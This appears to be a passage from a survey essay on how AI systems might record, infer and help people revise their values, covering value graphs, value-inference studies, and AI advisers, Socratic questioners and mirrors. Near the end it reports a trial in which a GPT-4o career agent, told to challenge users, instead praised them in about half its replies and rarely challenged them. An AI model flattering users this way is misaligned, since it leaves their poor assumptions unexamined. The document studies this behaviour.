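The single parents wanted to stop people from constantly asking for help without ever offering it. The equations for tests 1 and 2 require the opposite. The equation for test 1 is:

requests ÷ offers > 1

The inequality in this test should presumably run the other way. A member who has asked for ten favours and offered two passes, because her ratio is 5, while a member who has offered ten and asked for two fails with a ratio of 0.2. The formula for the degree of satisfaction has the same fault and gives the generous member −0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024), a shorter conference paper on the same model, contains the same equations.

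This problem is easy to correct, and it was found only because the model's tests are open to inspection. But members who saw only the label "balanced give and take" would approve of the graph, and an app that followed the equation would then favour the people they wanted to restrain. Most members won't read equations, so they would need to see how the test treats a few cases they know, such as a neighbour who always helps and never asks for help.

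Even a correct test involves judgements that members might want to make themselves rather than leave to engineers. Test 3 compares the actual distribution of tasks with a perfectly equal one and passes if the difference is below a set threshold. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much more work one volunteer may do than another before the arrangement counts as unfair. The test also gives every task the same weight, however long it takes, so an afternoon of moving furniture counts the same as posting a letter.

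### Recording a change as an edit

All five kinds of change in van de Poel's taxonomy correspond to edits of the graph.

| What changes | Edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Add a label node | Doctors add pain control to the principles of medical ethics |
| A value becomes relevant to something new | Give an existing node a number in a new context | Another community adopts uHelp and rates fairness |
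| A value gains or loses importance | Change a number | The single parents raise the importance of evenly shared work |
| People conceive of a value differently | Add a label node beneath it | Supporters of older people add "balanced division of labour" beneath fairness |
| People specify a value differently | Add or replace a property node | A community starts to count offers of help |

Osman and d'Inverno imagine how the last of these might come about. A community begins with test 2, which counts only the times that others chose a member to provide help. Some members volunteer repeatedly but nobody picks them, so the app stops them from asking for help. The community then adds test 1, which gives members credit for offering. Anyone who compares the two versions of the graph can see that the community's idea of reciprocity stayed the same and only the test changed.

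A community could also test an edit before adopting it. The program could apply the proposed version to last year's favours and list the requests it would have refused, and members could decide whether they accept those refusals. They would be testing a principle against their judgements about cases, much as people do when they search for reflective equilibrium.

The model has a notation for what one person or group believes about another's values. A community could use it to compare what members think their neighbours value with what those neighbours report. The comparison would reveal cases where each member privately rejects a norm but wrongly thinks everyone else supports it.

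However, the graph has no place to record the reasons for a change. A higher number for test 3 looks the same whether the single parents discussed shared work and decided that it matters, or software raised the number because members' habits had slowly shifted. The taxonomy therefore shows the change but not whether it was value revision or value drift. Designers could add a log of who proposed each edit and why, which would also let later members question a reason that no longer holds.

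### Asking people what they value

The most direct way to fill in the graph is to ask people about their values. Three doctors at Hospital del Mar agreed on a ranking of the four principles of medical ethics as they apply in their hospital, with justice first, followed by avoiding harm, autonomy, and doing good. Three more values came up in their discussion. Osman and d'Inverno are developing software that would show the doctors how well a medical decision fits these values and when a protocol might need to change. So far, the researchers have reported the list and the ranking. It is a separate question whether such feedback would lead doctors to decide differently or reconsider the ranking.

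An order doesn't specify how much more justice matters than doing good, so converting it into numbers adds information the doctors never gave. The doctors would also have to decide where each new value belongs. They might place pain control beneath both doing good and avoiding harm, which the graph allows.

The doctors were willing to discuss concepts, relations and rankings, but Osman and d'Inverno doubt that users of an app such as uHelp would have the time or ability. They suggest that AI could learn part of the graph from past behaviour, and people could then approve or reject the result. They accept that this would reduce the work people do but introduce the risk that the AI makes errors in learning.

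In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) describe how software and people might infer values together, from finding the relevant values to combining people's rankings of them. They distrust questionnaires because people give incomplete and hypothetical answers that may not match what they do. But behaviour is also ambiguous, since someone who installs solar panels may want to protect the climate, save money, both or neither. They would therefore use people's actions together with the reasons people give, and have software agents ask follow-up questions.

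Liscio and colleagues illustrate this with Amber, who takes part in an online discussion of COVID-19 rules. The software estimates that her value system differs noticeably from the group's, and her agent looks for an explanation. The list of values may lack something she cares about, the agent may have misjudged her values, or Amber may dispute the comparison with the group. The agent shows her which values it found in her arguments and asks, for instance, why she supported a particular proposal. Her values may still differ from the group's afterward, which Liscio and colleagues consider acceptable.

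They offer the example as an untested vision. Questions about concrete choices seem more likely to help Amber than a request to rank freedom against safety. But the agent here starts asking because Amber differs from other people. If it had misread her as typical, nothing would have prompted it to check, and she might never have learned of the mistake.

### When choices and reasons conflict

People often choose one thing and give reasons that point to another. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) tests ways to estimate a person's values in such cases. It uses a survey on energy policy from the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in which 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policies and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices. Four annotators had marked the values in the explanations,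 and the study used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

To estimate values from choices, a program needs data on which values each policy serves. The researchers counted a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 explanations of that policy mentioned it. A participant's score for a value is the total number of points she gave to the policies it is relevant to.

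Suppose a resident gives 60 points to letting inhabitants organise their own energy and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places. Cost-effectiveness and nature are relevant to both policies, so the program gives each a score of 100. The other three values, including self-determination, are relevant only to the first policy and score 60. But the only reason she writes down for supporting the first policy is that residents should decide for themselves, which expresses self-determination and neither of the two higher-scoring values.

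The program gives her stated reason priority over its own estimate. It rules out cost and nature as her reasons for the first policy and subtracts 60 points from each, which leaves both at 40. It then breaks the tie among the other three values in favour of the one she mentioned, self-determination, which ranks first. A further step handles people who name different values when explaining different policies by treating each value as relevant only to the policy whose explanation mentions it.

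Liscio and colleagues justify giving priority to reasons by citing the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something partly means treating considerations about it as reasons when deliberating. A value that guided the resident's choice should therefore appear in her explanation. This is plausible when people have deliberated, but some psychologists, notably Jonathan Haidt, argue that moral choices mostly come from intuition, in which case people may construct their explanations afterwards. Liscio and colleagues mention this view but set it aside because they aim to support deliberation, not to model how people make moral decisions.

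To test the methods, two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They agreed on 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged (45%). On those 122, the combined method matched their answer 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone.

That difference is large, but the choices-only method was a weak baseline. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so that method ranked it first or joint first for every participant, whatever they had chosen. A method that ignored choices and counted only the values in the explanations did almost as well as the combined method. The result therefore supports using what people write more than any particular way of resolving conflicts. No one asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

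Liscio and colleagues also designed a way to decide whom to ask first. A language model labels the values in each explanation, and the software starts with the people whose choices and reasons diverge most. In a simulation that used the existing labels as the participants' answers, this strategy did no better than picking people at random. It tended to select participants who had written very little, rather than those who had contradicted themselves, because few reasons produce a ranking full of ties, which looks very different from one that uses all 100 points.

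For someone who wants to revise her values, the conflict between her choices and her stated reasons may be more useful than the corrected estimate. A resident who writes about nature but gives all her points to the cheapest policy may have failed to live up to a value, or may care about nature less than she thought. If a program adopts her stated reasons without telling her, it hides the evidence that could have prompted her to ask which is true. Liscio and colleagues suggest that participants could look at a detected conflict and then change their choices, their explanations or the estimate.

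### Learning from comparisons

A third way to fill in a value system is to learn it from many choices between two options. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) separates what a value means from how much it counts. A value's meaning, called its grounding, is a score for how well each option serves that value. A person's value system gives each value a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and she prefers the option with the higher weighted total.

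Suppose uHelp must choose between two volunteers. Choosing Ana scores 0.9 for evenly shared work and 0.2 for reciprocity, and choosing Ben scores 0.3 and 0.8. A member who gives shared work a weight of 0.7 and reciprocity 0.3 would rate Ana at 0.69 and Ben at 0.45. With the weights reversed, she would rate Ana at 0.41 and Ben at 0.65. A standard statistical model turns such ratings into the probability of preferring one option, *e*, to another, *e*′:

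*p*(*e*, *e*′) = exp(*A*(*e*)) ÷ [exp(*A*(*e*)) + exp(*A*(*e*′))]

Here *A* is the weighted total, and the first member would prefer Ana with about 56% probability. Learning works in the opposite direction, from observed preferences to the scores and weights that best explain them.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not reduce a society to one set of weights. They describe it by a shared grounding, several sets of weights and an assignment of each person to one of them. Three measures determine how good the description is:

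- **Coherence** is the share of people's judgements about which option better serves a value that the grounding reproduces.
- **Representativeness** is the share of their overall preferences that their group's weights reproduce.
- **Conciseness** is how often the two most similar groups would prefer different options.

Giving everyone their own weights would represent people best, but it would produce many nearly identical groups. Favoring conciseness as well produces a short list of distinct outlooks, which a community could read and discuss more easily than hundreds of individual profiles.

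The method assumes that people in a society broadly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much it matters to them. This assumption would fail for the two uHelp communities, who disagree about what fairness is. A program that used a single definition of fairness for both could misrepresent their disagreement as a difference in priorities. Low coherence would be a warning sign, but only if members had judged fairness separately from their overall preference.

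Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to real data on train passengers' route choices and examined whether the learned value systems reflected the purpose of a trip, such as shopping or business. A match would show that the groups correspond to something real. But the same person may travel for business on Monday and for shopping on Saturday. If the weights change with the purpose of her trip, they may reflect what each trip requires rather than a change in her values.

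### Past choices and present values

All the methods that learn from behaviour start with what people have already done, which they do not always endorse. They may have acted out of habit, for lack of money or because there was no better option. Liscio and colleagues also point out that software cannot work out from behaviour alone both what a person prefers and how rationally she pursues it. A member who never asks for help may value independence, or she may be too embarrassed to ask.

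Software also shapes the record from which it learns. Suppose uHelp has enforced balanced give and take for years in a community where many members have grown old. In the record, nearly everyone who received help will also have offered it, because the app refused everyone else's requests. A program trained on this record would infer that the members care deeply about reciprocity, even if most of them had come to think the rule unkind. To detect that change, the program would have to survey the members and show them the refused requests as well as the completed favours.

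## Should an AI advise, question or mirror a person who is reconsidering their values?

An AI system that has an accurate record of someone's values must still decide how to use it when she asks for help. Suppose a lawyer can become a partner in her firm if she moves to another city. Her father lives near her, has Parkinson's disease and needs more help every month. She has always put her career first but has begun to doubt that she should. She asks an AI system whether to put her career before caring for her father.

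Philosophers have proposed several roles that the system could take.

| Role | A possible reply | What it assumes about her | What it leaves to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | "You ranked family above success, so you should stay. Moving and hiring a carer fits your ranking less well." | She can state her principles, and they are broadly sound | Choosing the principles and accepting or rejecting the advice |
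| Questioner | "What do you mean by caring for him? Does it have to be you?" | She can reason well once she sees the gaps in her thinking | Reaching the answer |
| Mirror | "You write that family comes first, but this year you cancelled six visits for work." | Her words and actions reveal values that she may overlook | Deciding whether to endorse the description |
| Several voices | A Confucian voice and a Stoic voice argue about what she owes her father | She can weigh rival outlooks | Judging between them |

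A system could also decide for the person. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, call this "exhaustive enhancement" and reject it, partly because it would stop moral progress. Many people in the nineteenth century held views about slavery and the role of women that few would defend now. If they had handed their moral decisions to machines that shared those views, the views might never have changed.

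### Advising her from her own principles

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that recommends what to do in light of moral principles, usually the user's own. Its advice takes the form "if these are your principles, then this is what you ought to do." Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed an early version in 2015. As Lara and Deckers describe it, the user picks values from a broad list and ranks them, and the system recommends the decision that fits the ranking. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) developed the idea further.

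Giubilini and Savulescu modelled the advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, has no personal stake or passions, and judges consistently. Unlike the observer, who would give everyone the same verdict, the advisor gives verdicts that depend on whose principles it applies.

Such a system would be good at helping people who know what they value and lack only facts or time. In their everyday examples, someone wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of, or wants free-range eggs but can't check the farms while standing in a shop. The lawyer lacks some facts too, and an advisor could find out what home care costs or how the disease usually progresses. But she is asking which of her values should come first, and the advisor can't begin until she has answered that.

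Giubilini and Savulescu recognise that many people can't state their principles. Their proposed AI advisor could ask such a user what she considers right in various situations and work out rules from her answers. It could also rank her options instead of naming only the best one.

Lara and Deckers object that the system recommends decisions that fit the values the user has chosen but never encourages her to question those values. She could change her ranking at any time, but they doubt she would, especially if she thought a reliable machine had approved her decisions. Savulescu and Maslen had themselves worried that users might defer to the machine instead of reflecting more deeply. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, warn that the system could become an echo chamber for the user's moral views.

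Giubilini and Savulescu reply that users would sometimes find an advisor's advice hard to accept, and that this would make them think again. They imagine the advisor telling a utilitarian, who believes in doing the most good for everyone, to give most of his income to charity. He might decide that he has a duty to give a substantial part, settle for a third instead of a half, or conclude that utilitarianism demands too much. Each response could bring him closer to reflective equilibrium. Similarly, the lawyer might rank family first, hear that she should refuse the partnership, and realise from her dismay that her work means more to her than she had admitted.

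This reply shows that an advisor can lead someone to question their principles by spelling out what those principles imply. But this only works when the advice is unwelcome. If the lawyer ranks career first out of habit, the advisor will tell her to move, and that answer will give her no reason to question the habit. Giubilini and Savulescu also present the advisor as a remedy for unreliable intuitions. A user who accepts that description has a reason to dismiss her dismay at the advice, even though that dismay could have led her to revise her ranking.

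They would have a panel of moral experts set basic filters on the principles the system accepts, so that it never recommended killing or stealing, for instance. *Limitations of Computational Morality*, a philosophical paper from 2026, notes that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible and that machines can have it. In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) see a dilemma. A system that only applies the user's values respects differences between people but can do very little to improve her values, while one that steers her towards particular values comes close to telling her what is right. Filters against killing would not help the lawyer, because both of her options are decent.

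### Advice that shows its reasoning

A user can follow an AI advisor's recommendation without understanding how it connects to her values. Lara and Deckers suspect that if the advisor stopped working, she might decide no better than before she had it. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) similarly argue that such systems should inspire people to act morally instead of merely telling them how to act.

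Galatolo and colleagues propose a framework in which the system has to show its reasoning. It starts with a description of a situation, *q*, and a set of abstract values, *V*, and proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the actions that would be relevant responses to *q*.
2. It works out the probable consequences of each action.
3. It turns each value *v* that bears on the situation into a precept for that situation, *p* = ψ(*q*, *v*), and explains why.
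4. It checks each consequence *c* against each precept, giving *E*(*p*, *c*) = 1 if the consequence satisfies the precept and 0 if it contradicts it, again with an explanation.

In the third step, which Galatolo and colleagues call abductive, the system assumes that a person is loyal in this situation and looks for a way of acting that would make her loyal. The fourth step is deductive, because it applies a rule to a case.

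For the lawyer, the system might turn loyalty into the precept "be there for your father while he still enjoys your company". If she moved, she would see him once a month, so that consequence would score 0. She could then dispute this specific precept. For example, she might argue that loyalty requires her to make sure he has good care, but not to provide it herself. She would then be specifying a value in Richardson's sense, and she might come to understand better what loyalty requires.

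However, the function ψ supplies only one precept for each value, and many precepts could count as loyal. The lawyer may also owe loyalty to colleagues who have relied on her for years. If a system showed her only the precept about her father, it would settle much of the question before she saw the scores. Most of the language models Galatolo and colleagues tested were also worse at deriving precepts than at applying them.

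The framework has no rule for weighing one value against another, so she would still have to decide whether loyalty outweighs achievement. But to avoid the echo chamber, Galatolo and colleagues would take the list of values from "the relevant moral authorities" of the population that the system serves, rather than from her. This seems a poor fit for someone beginning to doubt the outlook she grew up with. The list also stays fixed. She could reconsider what loyalty requires, but no step would prompt her to add or drop a value.

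### Questioning her without giving an answer

Lara and Deckers propose a Socratic assistant, an AI system that would question a user's moral reasoning. It would have no prepared list of values. The user would give a first answer, the assistant would examine it, and the user would then decide what to conclude. They compare the assistant to a midwife, as Plato compared Socrates, because it would help people form their own judgements.

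Some early educational software has been cited as a forerunner of AI that helps people reconsider their values. One program presented the real case of Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in an accident and insisted on his right to stop treatment. Students watched interviews with him, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. The program repeatedly asked them whether his request to be allowed to die should be granted, and showed them further information and perspectives that might change their minds.

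Lara and Deckers list several functions for their assistant, which suggest questions like these for the lawyer:

- Evidence: what makes her think that her father would decline faster with a paid carer?
- Concepts: does "caring for him" mean looking after him herself, or making sure that someone does it well?
- Logic: if nobody should have to give up a career for a relative, why does she expect her brother to do so?
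- Ethical plausibility: what do the main moral theories imply about her case, and does she know that many people would disagree with her?
- Her own condition: is she too tired to make an important decision today?
- Consequences and practicalities: if she moves, how will that affect her brother, and what arrangements would best fit her decision?

These questions could make her doubt her values even when she likes her first answer, whereas an advisor's recommendation might not. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) develops the assistant further, still with the aim of improving the user's ability to evaluate her own moral beliefs.

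Whoever chooses the questions can influence the answer. "How will your father feel when you leave?" and "How will you feel in ten years if you stay?" are both reasonable questions, but they draw attention to different considerations. The order of the questions could matter too, as it did for the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent bias towards particular values and theories, but some of their own criteria favour particular answers.

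One of these criteria concerns consistency. Suppose a user justifies one action by saying it makes everyone happier, and another by saying it respects a person, whatever its effect on happiness. The assistant would ask her for a higher principle that reconciles the two. But many philosophers believe that people have several basic duties and that no single principle ranks them. The lawyer might think she owes something to both her father and her own talents, without having a formula for combining these duties. She would not be contradicting herself, but the assistant would still press her to find a formula.

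The comparison with common opinion is also one-sided. If most people around her expect daughters to look after their parents, the assistant will ask her to think more carefully when she leans towards her career, but not when she leans towards staying. Lara and Deckers say the system should not favour common sense, but a user who gets extra questions whenever she disagrees with it may feel some pressure to conform.

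*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) adds that the emphasis on logical argument may leave too little room for emotion. If the lawyer said that she could not bear to leave, the assistant might treat this as a gap in her argument, even though it could be the most important thing she has said.

No set of questions seems wholly neutral, so the objection holds. But it is less serious because the lawyer can reject a question or answer it in a way nobody expected. Designers could also have the assistant explain why it asks each question and show her what it would have asked if she had leaned the other way.

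Other parts of the proposal fit the image of a midwife less well. Lara and Deckers expect people to trust the assistant more than they trust human advisers. They also suggest that users would trust software more if its personality traits were like theirs. Liking the assistant might then lead the lawyer to accept the answer that its question seems to imply.

### Mirroring her past words and actions

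Giubilini, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and colleagues correct an assumption in Giubilini and Savulescu's earlier work on the artificial moral advisor, which was that users could supply their values in advance. The newer paper argues that experience and choices keep reshaping people's values, and that people often learn what they value by observing what they do. An outsider who has seen their behaviour may notice patterns that they miss.

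Giubilini and colleagues therefore imagine iSAGE, a language model trained further on material that the user chooses about herself. This might include her reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, answers to questionnaires and records of her behaviour. When she asked for advice, she would get a description of the values that someone who has made her choices tends to put above others, and the decision that such a person would therefore probably make. She would also see how confident the system is and which evidence it used, so that she could challenge the description.

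Their example resembles the lawyer's situation. Alex cares about family and loyalty, phones her parents every week and visits them every holiday. Then she starts a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that the gaps between visits are growing, and suggests video calls before her next trips. It also tells her that, over the past year, career and success have become more important to her relative to family and loyalty. If so, her values have drifted, and learning this lets her decide whether she wants the change.

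But Alex's calendar would look the same if her priorities had not changed and her job left her no time to act on them. In that case, she may need a different job. A system that stated as fact that her values had changed could persuade her that she cares less about her parents than she does. It would do better to show her the missed visits and ask what they mean.

The main worry about a model built from someone's past is that it will make it harder for her to change. The lawyer has put work first for twenty years, so the model will probably describe her as someone who does and predict that she will take the partnership. That may be a good prediction, but she asked what she should do. If she treats the prediction as advice and moves, her decision becomes further evidence for the same description. Giubilini and colleagues mention the danger of self-fulfilling prophecies but do not try to resolve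 it.

Some features of the proposed system could help keep it from entrenching the user's past. The system would track changes over time and point out where her actions differ from her stated values. It might also forecast how her character could develop, so she could try to speed up or slow down the change. Even a description she rejects may teach her something, because she has to consider why it seems wrong. A mirror need not entrench the past if it presents the past as evidence about her rather than as a standard for her next choice.

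A harder problem is that a new value leaves few traces. The lawyer's doubt may so far be only an uneasy feeling after one visit to her father, compared with thousands of emails about work. A model that detects patterns will give that feeling little weight, although her revision may begin there. Her calendar also records how often she visits him but not what the visits are like.

An accurate description could even discourage her. Giubilini and colleagues imagine someone who thinks of himself as an environmentalist, learns how far he has fallen short, and abandons the cause. They present iSAGE as an untested proposal. The studies they cite suggest that language models can infer some preferences from information about a person, which is much easier than describing her moral character fairly.

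Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, argue that at critical moments AI should offer a view that differs from the user's and explain the reasons for it, rather than act as a moral mirror. They call this "constructive divergence". They also think AI should gradually withdraw its help as the user learns to reason without it. Offering a different view could interrupt a habit that an AI acting as a mirror would only describe. But a system that disagreed with the lawyer whichever way she leaned would be no more helpful than one that always agreed, so someone has to decide when a disagreement is worth raising.

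### Letting several voices disagree

Volkman and Gabriels agree with Lara and Deckers that dialogue can improve moral judgement, but they reject the idea that the AI should be a neutral questioner. They write that the historical Socrates "was a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They propose giving the user several AI mentors, each trained in a particular tradition and holding a definite point of view. For example, a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius could argue with the user and with each other.

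Volkman and Gabriels base their reasoning on how people have made moral progress. Scientists favour their own hypotheses and rely on colleagues with different ones to expose their biases. Volkman and Gabriels think that moral inquiry works in much the same way, with people who hold rival views arguing and writing books. A single machine designed to stand above the debate would leave out the rival views that make it productive. They would judge the mentors' success by how clearly, cogently, deeply and sensitively the user can take part in the conversation, as a teacher would judge a philosophy student.

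The Confucian mentor might tell the lawyer that what she owes her father is part of who she is, not an interest to balance against others. The Stoic might say that she can't control his illness, only how well she acts towards him, and that she could act well or badly in either city. A utilitarian might ask whether a trained carer would do more for him than she could. She may find that they disagree about what her question is. Each voice steers her, but openly, and the others give her reasons to resist.

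Someone still has to choose the voices. A feminist mentor might ask why families so often expect daughters to provide the care, but none of these three is likely to. The lawyer could also listen only to the mentor who agrees with her. And if one language model produced all the voices, their different styles might hide shared assumptions. Volkman and Gabriels mention a model trained on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett often mistook its output for his own. That shows how well a model can imitate a philosopher's prose, but a good mentor would also have to answer objections that the philosopher never considered.

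Volkman and Gabriels accept that many competing perspectives may make moral improvement harder, and they think philosophers ought to make things harder. This is reasonable for someone who has months to reflect, but the lawyer may have to answer her firm by Friday.

### Combining the roles

She could benefit from more than one kind of help. A mirror could show her the cancelled visits, and a questioner could ask whether they reflect a change of heart or a lack of time. Mentors from different traditions could suggest ways of understanding her duty that she had not considered. Once she had decided what mattered most, an advisor could compare care arrangements and travel times.

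Wu and colleagues tested a persona that mixes questioning, comfort and analysis. It came first only because their final score rewarded evenness, and the test used scripted dialogues without real users. A system that switches between roles also has to judge what its user needs, and may get this wrong. When the lawyer asks for advice, she may want facts, a challenge or sympathy. Letting her choose the role would avoid some mistakes, though people who most need a challenge may be the least likely to ask for one.

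The order of the roles also matters. If the AI gives advice first, the person may spend the rest of the conversation defending or resisting that advice without first working out what she values.

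## What happens when people examine their values with an AI?

Suppose the lawyer discusses her father and her career with an AI for a month, then tells a friend that it helped. She could mean that she felt understood, that she can now describe her values more clearly, that her values have changed, or that they have changed for good reasons. Researchers would need different evidence to test each of these claims.

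| Outcome | What the lawyer might say | What a study would need |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood | "It really gets me." | Her own rating |
| Describing her values more clearly | "I care about being the one who looks after him, not just about his being looked after." | Her descriptions before and after, and a check on their accuracy |
| Changing her values | "I used to put work first, and now I don't." | The same measure before and after, a comparison group and a later follow-up |
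| Changing them for good reasons | "I assumed he would hate having a carer, and I was wrong." | Her reasons for the change, and a judgement about whether they are good |

An AI that agrees with everything a person says could make her feel understood without making anything clearer to her. She might also learn to describe her values better without changing them, which could be a good result.

### A month of conversation with a chatbot

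In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people in their twenties, recruited through personal and professional networks, to chat with a bot called Day for about a month. They instructed Day, which ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4, to behave like a curious friend, without mentioning values. Participants talked about work, friends, games and food, and sent an average of 159 messages each. They also completed a 57-question survey based on a later version of Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes 19 values instead of ten.

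In interviews afterwards, participants first reviewed a graph an AI had made of the topics they had discussed. It grouped the topics under headings such as work, people and leisure, and came with the AI's reasoning and the messages behind it. On average, participants rated how accurately the graph represented their values at 3.95 out of 5. Several said it showed them connections they had missed. But a graph of this kind reflects only what someone talks about. One participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the AI would know her only through her job.

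Next, the AI answered five questions in the participant's place. One was about wealth and another was about community versus individual freedom. Participants had written the other three as questions they would ask a potential friend. They saw four answers to each question, without knowing how the AI had produced them, and rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

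| Whom the AI imitated | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, based on the chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant, based on the value survey | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Someone with random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The participant's opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants clearly recognised themselves more in the two imitations of them than in the others. However, a month of chats gave the AI only a slight advantage over a survey, and none on the question about wealth. With 20 participants, such small differences could easily be due to chance. The ratings also reflected both an answer's content and its style, so the AI's small lead may come from copying the phrasing in a participant's messages rather than from understanding her values better. Even the random persona scored near the middle of the scale, partly because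 its answers were agreeable and general enough to fit almost anyone.

Finally, the AI predicted how each participant would answer the value survey. Participants compared two unlabelled charts, one based on their own answers and one on the AI's, and 15 of the 20 chose their own. The AI's answers were within one point of theirs 63.6% of the time. Two random answers on a six-point scale would be that close about 44% of the time, so the AI did better than chance but was far from reliable. Agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.01 for freedom of thought to 0.48 for humility.

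Some of the errors are easy to understand. The AI concluded that one man cared little about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. After a woman described herself as embarrassed to exist, the AI inferred that avoiding public shame was extremely important to her, but she said she didn't really care what other people thought of her.

Reading the AI's reasoning changed how some participants saw themselves. One had rated caring for nature at 5, while the AI gave it 2. She thought the AI had a point, because she cared about nature a lot but did little for it. She could now describe her position more exactly, and she might want to close the gap between what she valued and what she did.

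Another participant's change is more doubtful. He had rated his country's security and stability a 5, but the AI gave it a 2 because he had never talked about it. He responded, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues treat his response as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. He may have learned something true about himself, but the AI's evidence was poor. Schwartz points out that people are seldom aware of their values until an action threatens one of them, so someone who lives in a stable country may value stability without ever mentioning it to a chatbot.

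Other participants realised that they had misread the survey. One had misunderstood questions about leadership and accepted the AI's reading of them. If she had retaken the survey, her scores would have changed even though her values had not. Researchers who measured values only by comparing surveys before and after could mistake such corrections for changes in values.

The ratings in this study mainly show whether people felt the AI had understood them, and the interviews add a few cases of people describing themselves more clearly. Yun and colleagues had no group that reflected without AI and did not measure participants' values again afterwards, so they could not tell whether anyone's values had changed. They also worry that an AI's portrait could make a temporary state look permanent. Many of their participants were moving country or starting a degree or career, and a month of conversation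 during exams may reflect the exam period more than what the person is usually like.

### A conversational agent compared with a written form

A randomised trial provides stronger evidence, although it was about career plans rather than values in general. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) describes the trial's results and examines its conversations. Four of the paper's six authors had also run the trial.

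Participants spent four days on a programme meant to help young adults explore careers and commit to one. On the first day, they identified the career goal that best fitted their interests, values and skills. They then chose an obstacle and a strategy for overcoming it, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. The researchers randomly assigned them to do this either by talking with an agent running on GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical questions in an online form. The trial ran twice in 2025, first with 165 students and then with 277 people from across the United States, 224 of whom completed it.

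Daily surveys suggested that both formats helped. But at the end of the larger study, people who had used the agent were slightly less committed to their plans and had more doubts about their careers than those who had used the form. They had also explored their options in less depth and had a weaker sense of purpose and meaning in life. These effects were small, between 0.04 and 0.08 in standardised units. But agent users were also slightly more flexible about their careers (0.06), and a month later they were exploring a wider range of them (0.13).

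The cheaper form did slightly better by the programme's own standard. But someone reconsidering her values may have good reason to feel less settled for a while, as the manager did when she first took her remorse seriously. The trial measured how firmly people held their plans and how much they doubted them, but not whether the plans suited their values or the doubts were justified.

To find out what might have caused the difference, Nepal and colleagues examined all 17,930 messages in the agent conversations from both studies. Two people independently coded a sample of 200 messages, recording what the agent did, such as praising, challenging or advising the participant, and how certain the participant sounded. The researchers then chose language models that matched the human coders well enough and used them to label the rest.

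In the larger study, the agent was instructed to reply in one or two sentences, not to be "overly agreeable", and to ask gently challenging questions. It kept to the length limit in 72% of its replies, but it praised or reassured participants in 51.7%, or about a third if brief openers such as "Great" don't count. It challenged them in only 1.2%, and more than half of the participants were never challenged. The rate was almost the same in the student study, at 1.1%, although the instructions there didn't include challenging anyone.

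The human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, so the exact rate is uncertain, but challenges were clearly rare. This is a practical problem for anyone building the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers describe. A designer could tell a model to question people's assumptions and get one that mostly agrees with them, without noticing. Nepal and colleagues suggest giving a second model the single task of raising one counterpoint per session, and counting how often it does so. Models newer than GPT-4o may follow such instructions better, but designers would still have to check the conversations to know.

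The praise seemed to have little to do with what people said. It followed about half of their messages, whether they were exploring options, describing a difficulty or giving a minimal answer, and about two-thirds of the messages in which they committed to something. People who received more praise did no worse on any measured outcome. This is only partly reassuring, because everyone received some praise and the researchers did not measure the quality of people's reasons. The lawyer, for example, could feel fine after a conversation that never questioned a poor assumption.

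The added doubt more likely came from pressure to decide. The agent asked each participant in the larger study to settle on a goal, obstacle, strategy or step about ten times on average. In about 15% of replies, people combined the options or said they didn't know instead of deciding. The agent almost always asked again, and just over half of these exchanges ended in a commitment. People worded those commitments less firmly than their other decisions, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The form asked for the same decisions once and accepted whatever people wrote.

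Participants whom the agent asked more often to decide reported more career doubt at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their initial doubt. The association was moderate (0.25 in standardised units) and was the only one of 32 that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But the researchers did not randomise the number of requests. The agent asked again when people were indecisive, and these people might have ended up more doubtful anyway. The student study showed a weaker association that could be due to chance.

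Nepal and colleagues recommend that an agent ask for a decision once and accept "I'm not sure" as an answer. This seems sensible even if the pressure turns out not to cause doubt. If the lawyer says she doesn't yet know whether her career comes first, that may be the most accurate answer she can give.

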